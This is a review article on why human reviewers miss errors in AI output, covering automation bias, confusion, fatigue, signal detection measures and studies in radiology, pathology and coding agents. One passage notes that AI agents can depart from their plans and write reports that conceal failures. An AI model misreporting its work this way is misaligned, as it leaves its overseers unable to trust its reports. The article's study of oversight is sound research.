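# Human limits in reviewing AI output: confusion, confirmation bias and fatigue

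## What a reviewer of AI output does and how review is measured

A reviewer of AI output is a person who checks what an AI system has produced, or proposes to do, before anyone acts on it, and who must accept, reject or escalate it. Hospitals, software teams and security centres rely on such checks, and some laws now require them. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were examining this kind of job decades before language models existed. Much of their work concerns how competent, well-meaning people let wrong outputs through.

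Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use the example of a hospital tool that looks for acute bleeding in CT scans of the head. By the time a radiologist opens a scan from the emergency department, the tool has highlighted the regions it scores as suspect and attached a probability of bleeding. The highlight is an alert, a signal that an item needs human attention. The highlight and the probability together also serve as an explanation, which in this field means anything shown to justify an AI output. The radiologist then looks for evidence in the highlighted regions and, if time allows, in the rest of the scan and the patient's notes. Finally, the radiologist gives a verdict by accepting the tool's reading, overruling it or passing the case to a senior colleague.

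The check can fail even when the reviewer completes every step. Confusion means that the reviewer misunderstands what the output states, what the explanation is evidence for, or what the system has done. For example, a radiologist may mistake the probability score for a measure of how severe the bleed is. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or weight evidence in favour of what one already believes. Fatigue covers several declines that come from the work itself. People detect less as a monitoring task goes on (the vigilance decrement), respond less to alerts after many that proved false or unimportant (alert fatigue), and approve requests by habit after many that were harmless (approval fatigue).

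Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output and neglect information that contradicts it. It can cause omission errors, such as a radiologist missing a bleed because the tool didn't mark it, and commission errors, such as reporting a bleed because the tool marked something harmless. It is easily confused with confirmation bias, which starts from the reviewer's own belief. When the AI contradicts that belief, automation bias makes the reviewer more likely to accept the AI's output, while confirmation bias makes them more likely to reject it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "false confirmation" for cases where the AI repeats the reviewer's own mistake and so reinforces it, which may leave the reviewer more confident than before. Both biases lead reviewers to accept wrong outputs, so only a record of what the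 reviewer thought beforehand can tell them apart.

### Outputs, alerts and actions

The simplest form of review is checking one finished output, as in the head scan. The output doesn't change while the reviewer decides whether it is right. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that a language model's output may be a long text or a program with no single correct answer. The reviewer then has to work out what would count as wrong.

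A security analyst triages alerts by deciding which events in a queue flagged by a detector deserve an investigation. Many of the events are harmless, and the analyst seldom has time to settle each one. The serious mistake is to dismiss a true alert. Events that the detector failed to flag never enter the queue, so the analyst doesn't review them.

Approving an agent's actions is harder still. An AI agent carries out many steps towards a goal with tools such as a file editor or a web browser, and at some steps it stops to ask permission. The reviewer must judge an action before it happens, and its effects may depend on what the agent did earlier and plans to do next. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the reviewer has to keep track of the agent's goal, plan, current state and past actions, which are spread across reasoning traces, tool calls and messages that appear faster than anyone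 can properly read them. The reviewer is usually also the user who set the task and wants it finished. A wrong approval can let the agent delete files or move money, which may be impossible to undo.

A reviewer who approves or overrules cases one at a time will struggle to notice that a tool has slowly become worse. Gaube and colleagues assign the task of detecting this decline to a separate layer of oversight that works from aggregate data over days or weeks.

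### The job that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an influential paper on process plants and flight decks, helps explain why reviewers are in a weak position. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Both tasks require skills and knowledge that the operator no longer gets to practise. Manual skills fade without use. People learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result, and they recall that knowledge well only if they use it often. Even understanding the plant's current state takes time, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators monitoring automated systems in 1983 could still draw on their years of manual control, but she warned that later generations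 would lack that experience.

She also saw a contradiction in asking operators to check automatic control that was installed because it does the job better than they do. If the computer weighs more factors, more quickly and by more exact criteria, nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make those decisions, it is unclear on what basis the operator should accept or refuse them. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she concluded. She did not trust the classic remedy of making operators keep a log, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a person must monitor decisions in detail, she argued, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

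This argument rests mostly on reasoning from cases, and its strength varies with the task. It is weaker when an answer is much easier to check than to produce. For example, a reviewer who could not have written a program may still be able to run it on inputs with known results. The argument is strongest for outputs such as a risk score, where the truth emerges late or never. Mitchell and colleagues extend it to AI agents and cite early signs that heavy use of AI weakens the critical skills that oversight requires, but their position paper adds no new experiment.

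### Four outcomes and two numbers

To determine whether a reviewer is failing, one has to count faulty and sound items separately. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint signals, provides a way to do this.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is faulty | Hit | Miss |
| AI output is sound | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

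In the usual teaching example, which NYU's *Signal Detection Theory* also uses, a radiologist searches a scan for a tumour, and finding one is a hit. When reviewing AI output, a hit is finding an error in the output. A radiologist who overrules an AI tool that flagged a bleed in a healthy brain therefore scores a hit, even though there is no bleed to find. The hit rate, or error-catching rate, is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs they reject.

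Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed this framework for human oversight of AI in particular in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, covering both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They note that someone must first choose a standard of fairness, because without one there is no fact about which outputs are unfair.

The theory assumes that each item arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty items arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a certain level of suspicion, and that level is the criterion. Two formulas, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out with their assumptions, separate the reviewer's ability from the reviewer's readiness to object:

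d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average faulty item and the average sound item on the scale of suspicion. A reviewer with a d' of 0 cannot tell faulty items from sound ones. The criterion, c, is 0 for a reviewer who favors neither accepting nor rejecting, negative for one who is quick to reject, and positive for one who needs a lot of evidence to reject an item.

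Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. The z values are 0.84 and −1.28, which gives a d' of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. Some weeks later the same reviewer catches 60% and wrongly rejects 3%. The z values are now 0.25 and −1.88, which gives a d' of 2.13 and a c of 0.81. The reviewer now misses 40% of faulty outputs instead of 20%, but d' is almost unchanged, so they are no worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. The higher c means that they need more evidence before they reject an output.

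Training in recognising faults would do little for this reviewer, who recognises them as well as ever. Stanislaw and Todorov report that when factory inspectors find fewer defects late in a shift, the reason is usually that their criterion has changed, and that this diagnosis has led to remedies that would have failed if sensitivity had been falling. They also describe how specialists in the 1940s classified the same X-ray differently, which later turned out to be partly because they used different criteria. Radiologists then received instructions to go through all images with a low threshold and re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold.

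Sensitivity is independent of the criterion only if suspicion follows a normal curve with equal spread for both faulty and sound items, and you can't tell whether it does from accept-or-reject verdicts alone. Small samples can also produce extreme rates. A reviewer who catches five out of five faults has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faulty items, which lowers this hit rate to 92%. It adds the same amounts to the numbers of false alarms and sound items.

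Terms also vary between papers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same formulas to score people's checking of AI-assisted work. It describes over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient towards the work, which is a high c in the formula.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

The most obvious measure of review is the share of final verdicts that were right, but this share can rise when review gets worse. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty.

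| | Faults caught | Faults missed | Sound outputs rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80 | 20 | 90 | 89.0% |
| Later | 60 | 40 | 27 | 93.3% |
| Accepting everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |

Accuracy rises by four points even though missed faults double. Someone who approved all 1,000 outputs without reading them would also beat the reviewer's original score. Sound outputs outnumber faulty ones here, as they do with any reasonably good AI system, so accuracy depends mostly on the verdicts on sound outputs.

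The remedy is to report results separately for the items the AI got right and those it got wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues did this in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), using ten datasets from medicine, misinformation detection and other fields, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. Their estimates imply that seeing the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points where the AI was wrong. The pooled result is a gain of about three points, which hides the fact that advice made people worse at catching the AI's errors, the job a reviewer is there to do.

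Average error can also hide cases where experts give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues had 28 trained pathology staff estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points alone to 11.7 with the AI. The researchers then checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level one kind of DNA test requires. In 67 of 560 assisted assessments, participants switched from their own earlier answer on this question to the AI's. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assisted assessments. The study was small,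 and participants viewed the images on a web page without the clinical background a pathologist would normally have, but the 38 reversals are fairly clear cases of automation bias.

The researchers could isolate those cases because they had each participant's unaided answer, which much of the literature now records. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them recorded a decision before showing the advice. Sixteen reported final accuracy, which alone does not show whether people relied on the AI at the right times. The rate of agreement with the AI does not show this either, because a person may agree with a correct answer after careful thought or without reading it. Even the common measure of over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong advice, does not distinguish a reviewer who abandoned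 a correct answer from one who had already made the same mistake as the AI. A newer pair of measures excludes cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. The first is the share of initial mistakes that reviewers corrected after receiving correct AI advice, and the second is the share of correct initial answers that they kept after receiving wrong advice.

People in Berger and colleagues' datasets adopted advice that contradicted their first answer in 34% of cases when the advice was correct and in about 20% when it was wrong. With correct advice treated as the signal, as Berger and colleagues do, those rates give a d' of only about 0.4. People mostly kept their first answer and had little ability to tell when they should change it.

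Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which outputs were wrong. The pathology study used cell-by-cell annotations to establish this. In ordinary operation, missed errors and correct acceptances are both logged as approvals, so an organisation that counts only approvals and rejections cannot calculate its reviewers' hit rate or false alarm rate.

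## Confusion: how outputs and explanations are misread

A reviewer who examines a faulty output carefully may still approve it out of confusion. They may have more material than they can absorb, or they may run a sensible check that cannot expose the fault.

### Too much material

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some saw only the predicted price, while others also saw the model's formula, with the amount it added for each bathroom or square foot.

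The model priced one apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the model's formula corrected this price less than people who did not, and the result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels. Yet those who saw a formula with only two factors were the best at predicting the model's output.

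The researchers suspected that the formula drew people's attention away from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed half the participants a warning in red that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the formula did worse, as before. With it, both groups moved further from the model's price, and the gap between them essentially disappeared. This is consistent with information overload, but such a specific warning would help anyone who had missed the oddity, whatever the reason. The experiment also tested only laypeople working with one kind of model.

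Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that precedes the answer, which gives reviewers far more to read than a formula does. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to diagnose errors in such texts found them too long, repetitive and badly structured to follow as a whole. They lost track of the reasoning where the model corrected itself or jumped to a new idea. Their approaches also differed, with some judging the initial plan, some going to the key assumptions, and one searching for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling.

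### Losing track of the system

Situation awareness is the human factors term for a person's grasp of the relevant state of a system and its surroundings. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people lose it as they move from doing a task to watching an agent do it. Developers who delegate to coding agents become distant from the code they must review, and have trouble finding and fixing even simple problems. Reviewers may be unable in practice to answer some reasonable questions, such as why the agent changed its plan.

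Mode confusion is a more specific failure, familiar from aircraft cockpits. The operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another, and so misjudges what it will do next. For example, a coding agent might have one mode that proposes edits and another that applies them immediately. A reviewer who thinks the agent is only proposing edits may take their time over a change that is already in the file.

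Reviewers who cannot follow everything rely on shortcuts. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. But an agent can depart from its plan, and its reports sometimes conceal failures, so a reviewer who reads only the plan and the final report has not checked the work itself. Some of the evidence comes from developers' own accounts, which are more useful for showing how reviewers lose track than how often they do.

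### Misreading an explanation

A short, clear explanation can also mislead. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician handled five cases alone and 12 with a recommendation presented as the output of a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. Each recommendation came with no explanation, a placebo sentence about diagnostic codes, a list of four features from the patient's history, or prescribing rules of thumb. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient, and a clinician scored 1 for choosing a best option, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

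| Recommendation | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct (all explanation types) | 0.384 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong, placebo sentence | 0.311 |
| Wrong, patient features | 0.262 |
| Wrong, rules of thumb | 0.327 |

Correct recommendations did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy, and wrong ones lowered it. Clinicians scored lowest when wrong recommendations came with the list of patient features, the only type of explanation with which they did significantly worse than when working alone. However, the differences among the explanation types were not significant. The study therefore gives good evidence that explanations failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice, and weaker evidence that the simple explanations lowered accuracy further. Clinicians' confidence did not fall with their accuracy, averaging 3.67 out of 5 both when they worked alone and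 when they saw wrong advice with patient features.

The feature list could be misread because it named facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model, and such facts can be true and relevant even when the drug is a poor choice. In one case the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, which guidelines disfavour for someone with that patient's heart disease. To catch the error, a clinician had to check the drug against the heart condition, and a list of influential features does not include that check.

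Later work examined the reasoning that language models write out, which looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences a later one depends on. They took the reasoning of two models on school mathematics problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it had depended on the deleted one. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed a later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

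In one example, the later sentence stated that each sprint in the problem was 60 metres long. The earlier sentence that mattered was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. A reader would naturally choose a different sentence, which gave the 60-metre figure, but the model could do without it because the figure was also in the original question. The test therefore penalises readers for choosing information that was relevant but available elsewhere. It still shows that people cannot reliably reconstruct from the text what drove the model. A reviewer can judge whether an answer is right by checking each step for truth and arithmetic, whatever role the step played, but has much less evidence about why an agent took an action.

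### Six ways to show the same reasoning

Since reviewers will read reasoning anyway, its format might matter. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 participants. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, factual question-answering and logic, and kept only those it answered correctly in every format. They then inserted a single error into some of the texts. Each participant looked for errors in one problem, shown in all six formats in random order. On another problem, they rated how much they would rely on the reasoning.

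| Format | What the reviewer sees | Named as favourite | False alarm rate | Errors located | Reliance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | An answer without worked reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain chain of thought | Steps in sequence | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Self-consistency | The majority answer's steps, with an agreement score | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
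| Least-to-Most | A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

With the plain chain of thought, participants located the most errors and raised the fewest false alarms, which suggests higher sensitivity if locating the error counts as a hit. With Least-to-Most, they located nearly as many errors but also objected to far more sound texts, as people do when they need less evidence to reject something. Plan-and-Solve, the overall favourite, did badly on both measures.

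Participants' opinions of the formats were a poor guide to how well they performed with them. Least-to-Most received the most votes as the best format for locating errors and for critical evaluation, but it also produced the most false alarms. Plan-and-Solve received the most votes for confidence in a decision and the second-highest reliance rating, but participants located little more than half of its errors. A team that chose its review screen by asking reviewers which they liked could easily choose a worse one.

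The gap between 95.5% and 52.2% of errors located is large enough to take seriously, but the exact ranking of the formats is unreliable. Each participant saw each format only once in the error-detection task, so the differences in false alarms depend on a few verdicts. Participants also saw the same problem six times in a row, which let them compare versions. In the factual questions, only Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts contained errors, so the formats were not tested in quite the same way.

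### Checks that could not have found the fault

In the experiments described so far, the screen showed everything the reviewer needed to reach a verdict. But a reviewer of an agent's work often has to produce the evidence by running the program or questioning the agent. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how people do this and where they go wrong.

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. The interviewees checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short, or after the AI had done well for a while. Several kept prompting, approving commands and asking for fixes without evaluating the output beyond whether it seemed to work. Some knew they were cutting corners, while others realised it only when something went visibly wrong, as when one interviewee's AI cited an article that did not exist.

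In the main study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before submitting their work. On the last two it had an obvious defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked.

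Participants readily identified the obvious defects, which were hard to overlook because participants could not hand over a task until the checks passed. They found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, at 4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first round of tasks and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second.

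Most participants did try to check the work. The researchers traced what happened on each task from logs, messages and test code.

| Outcome on tasks with a silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not one that exposed the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
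| Fixed the defect after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed the defect without a targeted test | 2 |

The largest group of failures came from generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its code. One task involved adding up members' charges and refunds, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example ran without trouble, and a test with a cancelled charge, though relevant to the task, would also have passed. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero. Participants who ran other tests had evidence that the code worked, but only for cases the defect did not affect.

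In nine cases the participant had already produced evidence of the defect and still handed over faulty code. In five of these they looked at an output that exposed the defect and did not see what it meant. A reviewer needs to know what the right total would be to recognise a wrong one, and someone who runs the code to find out what it does may accept whatever it returns.

Participants' success depended heavily on the defect. They fixed the refund error in nine of 12 cases, but only one of 12 noticed that a scheduling program merged classes when one ended at the same moment another began. Success also rose with self-rated Python skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

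Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but fixing a defect itself takes time. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they succeeded. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably show who was checking well.

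After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had worked. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but when they did, they recognised the defect more often. There was no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain part of this gain. The tasks were also short, and one participant admitted trying less hard because the stakes felt low. A developer responsible for a real product might try harder, but would also have much more code to check.

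### When checking is cheaper than solving

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes three options for a reviewer: accept the AI's answer, solve the task without it, or use the explanation to verify the answer. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks an error. An explanation should reduce the acceptance of wrong answers only if it makes verifying an answer take much less effort than solving the task. In many earlier experiments, explanations did not save that much effort. For example, to check an AI's explanation of its answer about a text, people had to read the text, which was most of the work of answering the question themselves.

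The researchers tested this with mazes because they could vary the effort of solving a maze separately from the effort of checking an answer. A simulated AI picked one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path did not reliably change how often people accepted wrong answers on small and medium mazes, which they could solve without great effort. On the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the path was highlighted. The same path written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, because it was hard work to follow.

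Two further results support the argument. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This suggests they weighed effort against reward, and that some over-reliance is a choice people can change.

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok (2023) similarly argues that an explanation is useful for a decision to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that whether it faithfully describes the model's inner process is largely irrelevant. The paper lists 29 comparisons from earlier studies between people working with AI and either working alone. In 24 of them, the explanation did not allow verification, and in 21 of those, people and AI together did not do better than both people alone and AI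 alone. In the other three they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, without the explanation. In all five comparisons where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok also judged which explanations allowed verification, and did so when the results were already known.

The antidepressant and apartment studies fit this account, because a list of patient features doesn't verify a prescription, and knowing the value of a bathroom didn't show whether the final price was reasonable. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly with language models. The researchers gave 125 students worked solutions to school mathematics problems, either as ordinary text or in one of three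 interactive formats. The interactive formats kept the problem in view, gave each quantity its own colour and let students go through the steps. Accuracy was 73.5% with text and 85.6% with the best format, a diagram that linked each step to the quantities it used.

That gain is less impressive than it looks, because nine of every ten solutions contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any of the groups. The share of students' answers that named the faulty step also rose, from 66.1% to 85.2%, and this is stronger evidence because students could not have achieved it just by calling every solution wrong. Lim and colleagues found that more elaborate formats often made errors harder to locate, but a plan or template gives the reviewer more to check, whereas the diagram made the existing steps easier to compare with the problem.

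*Looks Fine to Me* reveals a gap in the verification-cost argument. Testing a charge against an equal refund would have taken a moment, so the effort of running that check can't explain why participants missed the defect. The hard part was working out which check to run. Many also believed they had already verified the work, so they had no reason to weigh the effort of checking further. In the maze, by contrast, the explanation showed exactly what to inspect, and every wrong answer had a visible flaw. An explanation of a program or a diagnosis may be easy to follow and have no visible flaw, because the error lies in something it leaves out.

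### Uncertainty scores, sources and failure signals

A confidence score is quick to read and can point a reviewer to doubtful cases. Fok notes that highlighting the influential words in a text helped people no more than showing the AI's confidence. But a score can guide attention only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. In the antidepressant study, the top recommendation always came with a predicted 70% to 80% chance that the patient would stay on the drug, whether the recommendation was good or bad, so the number couldn't help clinicians tell which it was. Even an informative score shows only that an output may be wrong, not where the error is.

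The self-consistency format displayed another sign of certainty, a score for agreement between several attempts by the same model. Participants located 73.2% of errors in that format, fewer than with the plain chain of thought, and nobody named it as a favourite. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the score, because the reasoning texts differed as well. Agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, since a model can misread a question the same way in every attempt.

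Links to source evidence come closest to making an AI's answer easy to verify. If an AI answers a factual question and quotes the sentence that contains the answer, a reviewer can confirm it in seconds, provided the source is trustworthy. Fok contrasts this with highlighted words in a review that the AI has classified as positive, which show what influenced the classification but still leave the reviewer to judge the whole text. A quotation works less well for a summary or a recommendation, where the problem may be a passage that the AI ignored. A link also helps only if the reviewer opens it, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people take the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

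Visible failure signals had the clearest effects: the red message about the odd apartment, the path that turned blue, and the failed checks on the agent's code. Each showed people where to look. But the researchers knew in advance which items were unusual or wrong, so every signal was justified. In ordinary use, something has to detect the fault first, and the most troublesome faults are the ones automatic checks miss. Reviewers may then take the absence of a signal as proof that the work is sound. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* described their reaction when the tests and required checks passed: "I assumed the solution was correct."

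A visible failure may also make people more careful with the next output, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after an obvious one, but in only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and overall participants did about as well on silent defects after an obvious failure (40%) as before one (39%).

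## Deference: how the AI's answer becomes the reviewer's answer

Reviewers sometimes understand an output and have what they need to reject it, yet still adopt it or correct it only partly. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that isolated this behaviour in 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. For about half of the teachers, four answers were correct, so the suggestion was too harsh and the fair mark was 8. For the rest, only one answer was correct, so the suggestion was too lenient and the fair mark was 2.

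The teachers then gave their own mark. The suggested mark was three points away from the fair one, which they could have found by counting the correct answers. When the suggestion supposedly came from a colleague, the teachers' marks were an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark in the harsh case and 1.9 points in the lenient one.

### How the displayed answer takes hold

Anchoring is the tendency for a judgement to stay close to a value the person has already seen. The reviewer starts from the displayed answer, adjusts it to fit the evidence, and stops too soon. The teachers' marks fit this pattern, but no group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so the teachers' own habits may explain some of the distance. Several said they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances, which could raise a mark of 2 whatever the screen suggested.

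How far reviewers adjust a suggestion depends partly on how much they trust its source. Goulas and colleagues tested this by randomly telling teachers that a suggested mark came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. In the harsh case, the average distance from the fair mark was 22% larger under the AI label, an extra 0.30 points on a distance of about 1.39. This estimate adjusts for differences between the teachers; the unadjusted gap is only 0.20 points, or 14%. In the lenient case, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size in either direction.

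The researchers attribute most of the extra deference to teachers seeing a strict AI as competent. This explanation is less secure than the effect itself, because teachers rated the grader's ability only after they had marked the work, and on average they rated the human grader as more able in both cases. Deference is also not limited to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from an AI.

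In daily work, reviewers trust an AI mainly because it has been accurate before. Interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* checked less after the AI had done well for a while. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people who accepted more of a biased AI's advice also rated it as more helpful (correlation 0.43), though either could have influenced the other. A good record is a sound reason to expect the next output to be right, but it doesn't help the reviewer identify the outputs that are wrong.

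Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing. A reviewer who accepts an answer can stop there, while one who rejects it usually needs a better answer and a reason that would satisfy a colleague. In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when checking took little effort compared with solving the task. Sánchez suggests that this may be why AI helps doctors more with some tasks than others. A radiologist can check a highlighted spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Legal risk may also discourage disagreement, since a doctor who rejects a correct recommendation could be liable for disregarding it. But a doctor could also be liable for following a wrong one, so legal risk alone doesn't favour acceptance.

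### The mammography experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a well-known 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, measured deference among experts. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. For each image, they chose a BI-RADS category, a standard classification of breast findings that helps determine the next step in a patient's care. The researchers controlled the system's suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

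| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists with more than 15 years of experience on average still gave the wrong category more often than the right one when the AI's advice was wrong. The lead author told RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal, that the effect on these highly experienced readers was a surprise.

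The figures don't measure how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy, because they compare different images. If the images with wrong advice were also harder, radiologists would have made more mistakes on them anyway. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level can follow a wrong suggestion, but a screening clinic can't use it to predict how often its own staff will do so.

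### Separating bad advice from difficult cases

A study of ear infections shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students to classify 21 photographs of children's eardrums as showing a normal eardrum, fluid behind it, or an acute infection. Participants then saw the same photographs in a new order with invented AI probabilities, which favoured the wrong diagnosis for three of the images.

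Working alone, participants were right 67% of the time on the 18 images that would later come with correct advice, and 41% of the time on the three that would come with wrong advice. With the advice on screen, they were right 83% and 25% of the time. The gap between the two sets of images grew from 26 points to 58, so almost half of the final gap existed before anyone saw advice. A comparison like the one in the mammography experiment would have shown only the 58-point gap.

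The fall from 41% to 25% is a better estimate of the damage, though some answers might have changed on a second viewing without any advice. On the three images with wrong advice, participants' first answer was correct in 322 cases, and they abandoned it in 174 of them (54%). In the other 455 cases their first answer was wrong, and they corrected it only 44 times.

Radiographers and students lost less accuracy in an experiment with a real and rather poor AI. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 94 people to judge X-rays of the arm and hand. Participants first answered alone, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw its diagnosis and percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and it gave one wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence. Participants' accuracy rose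 from 49.2% to 62.6% on the examinations the AI got right and fell from 62.3% to 57.5% on those it got wrong, though the researchers report that the fall was not significant.

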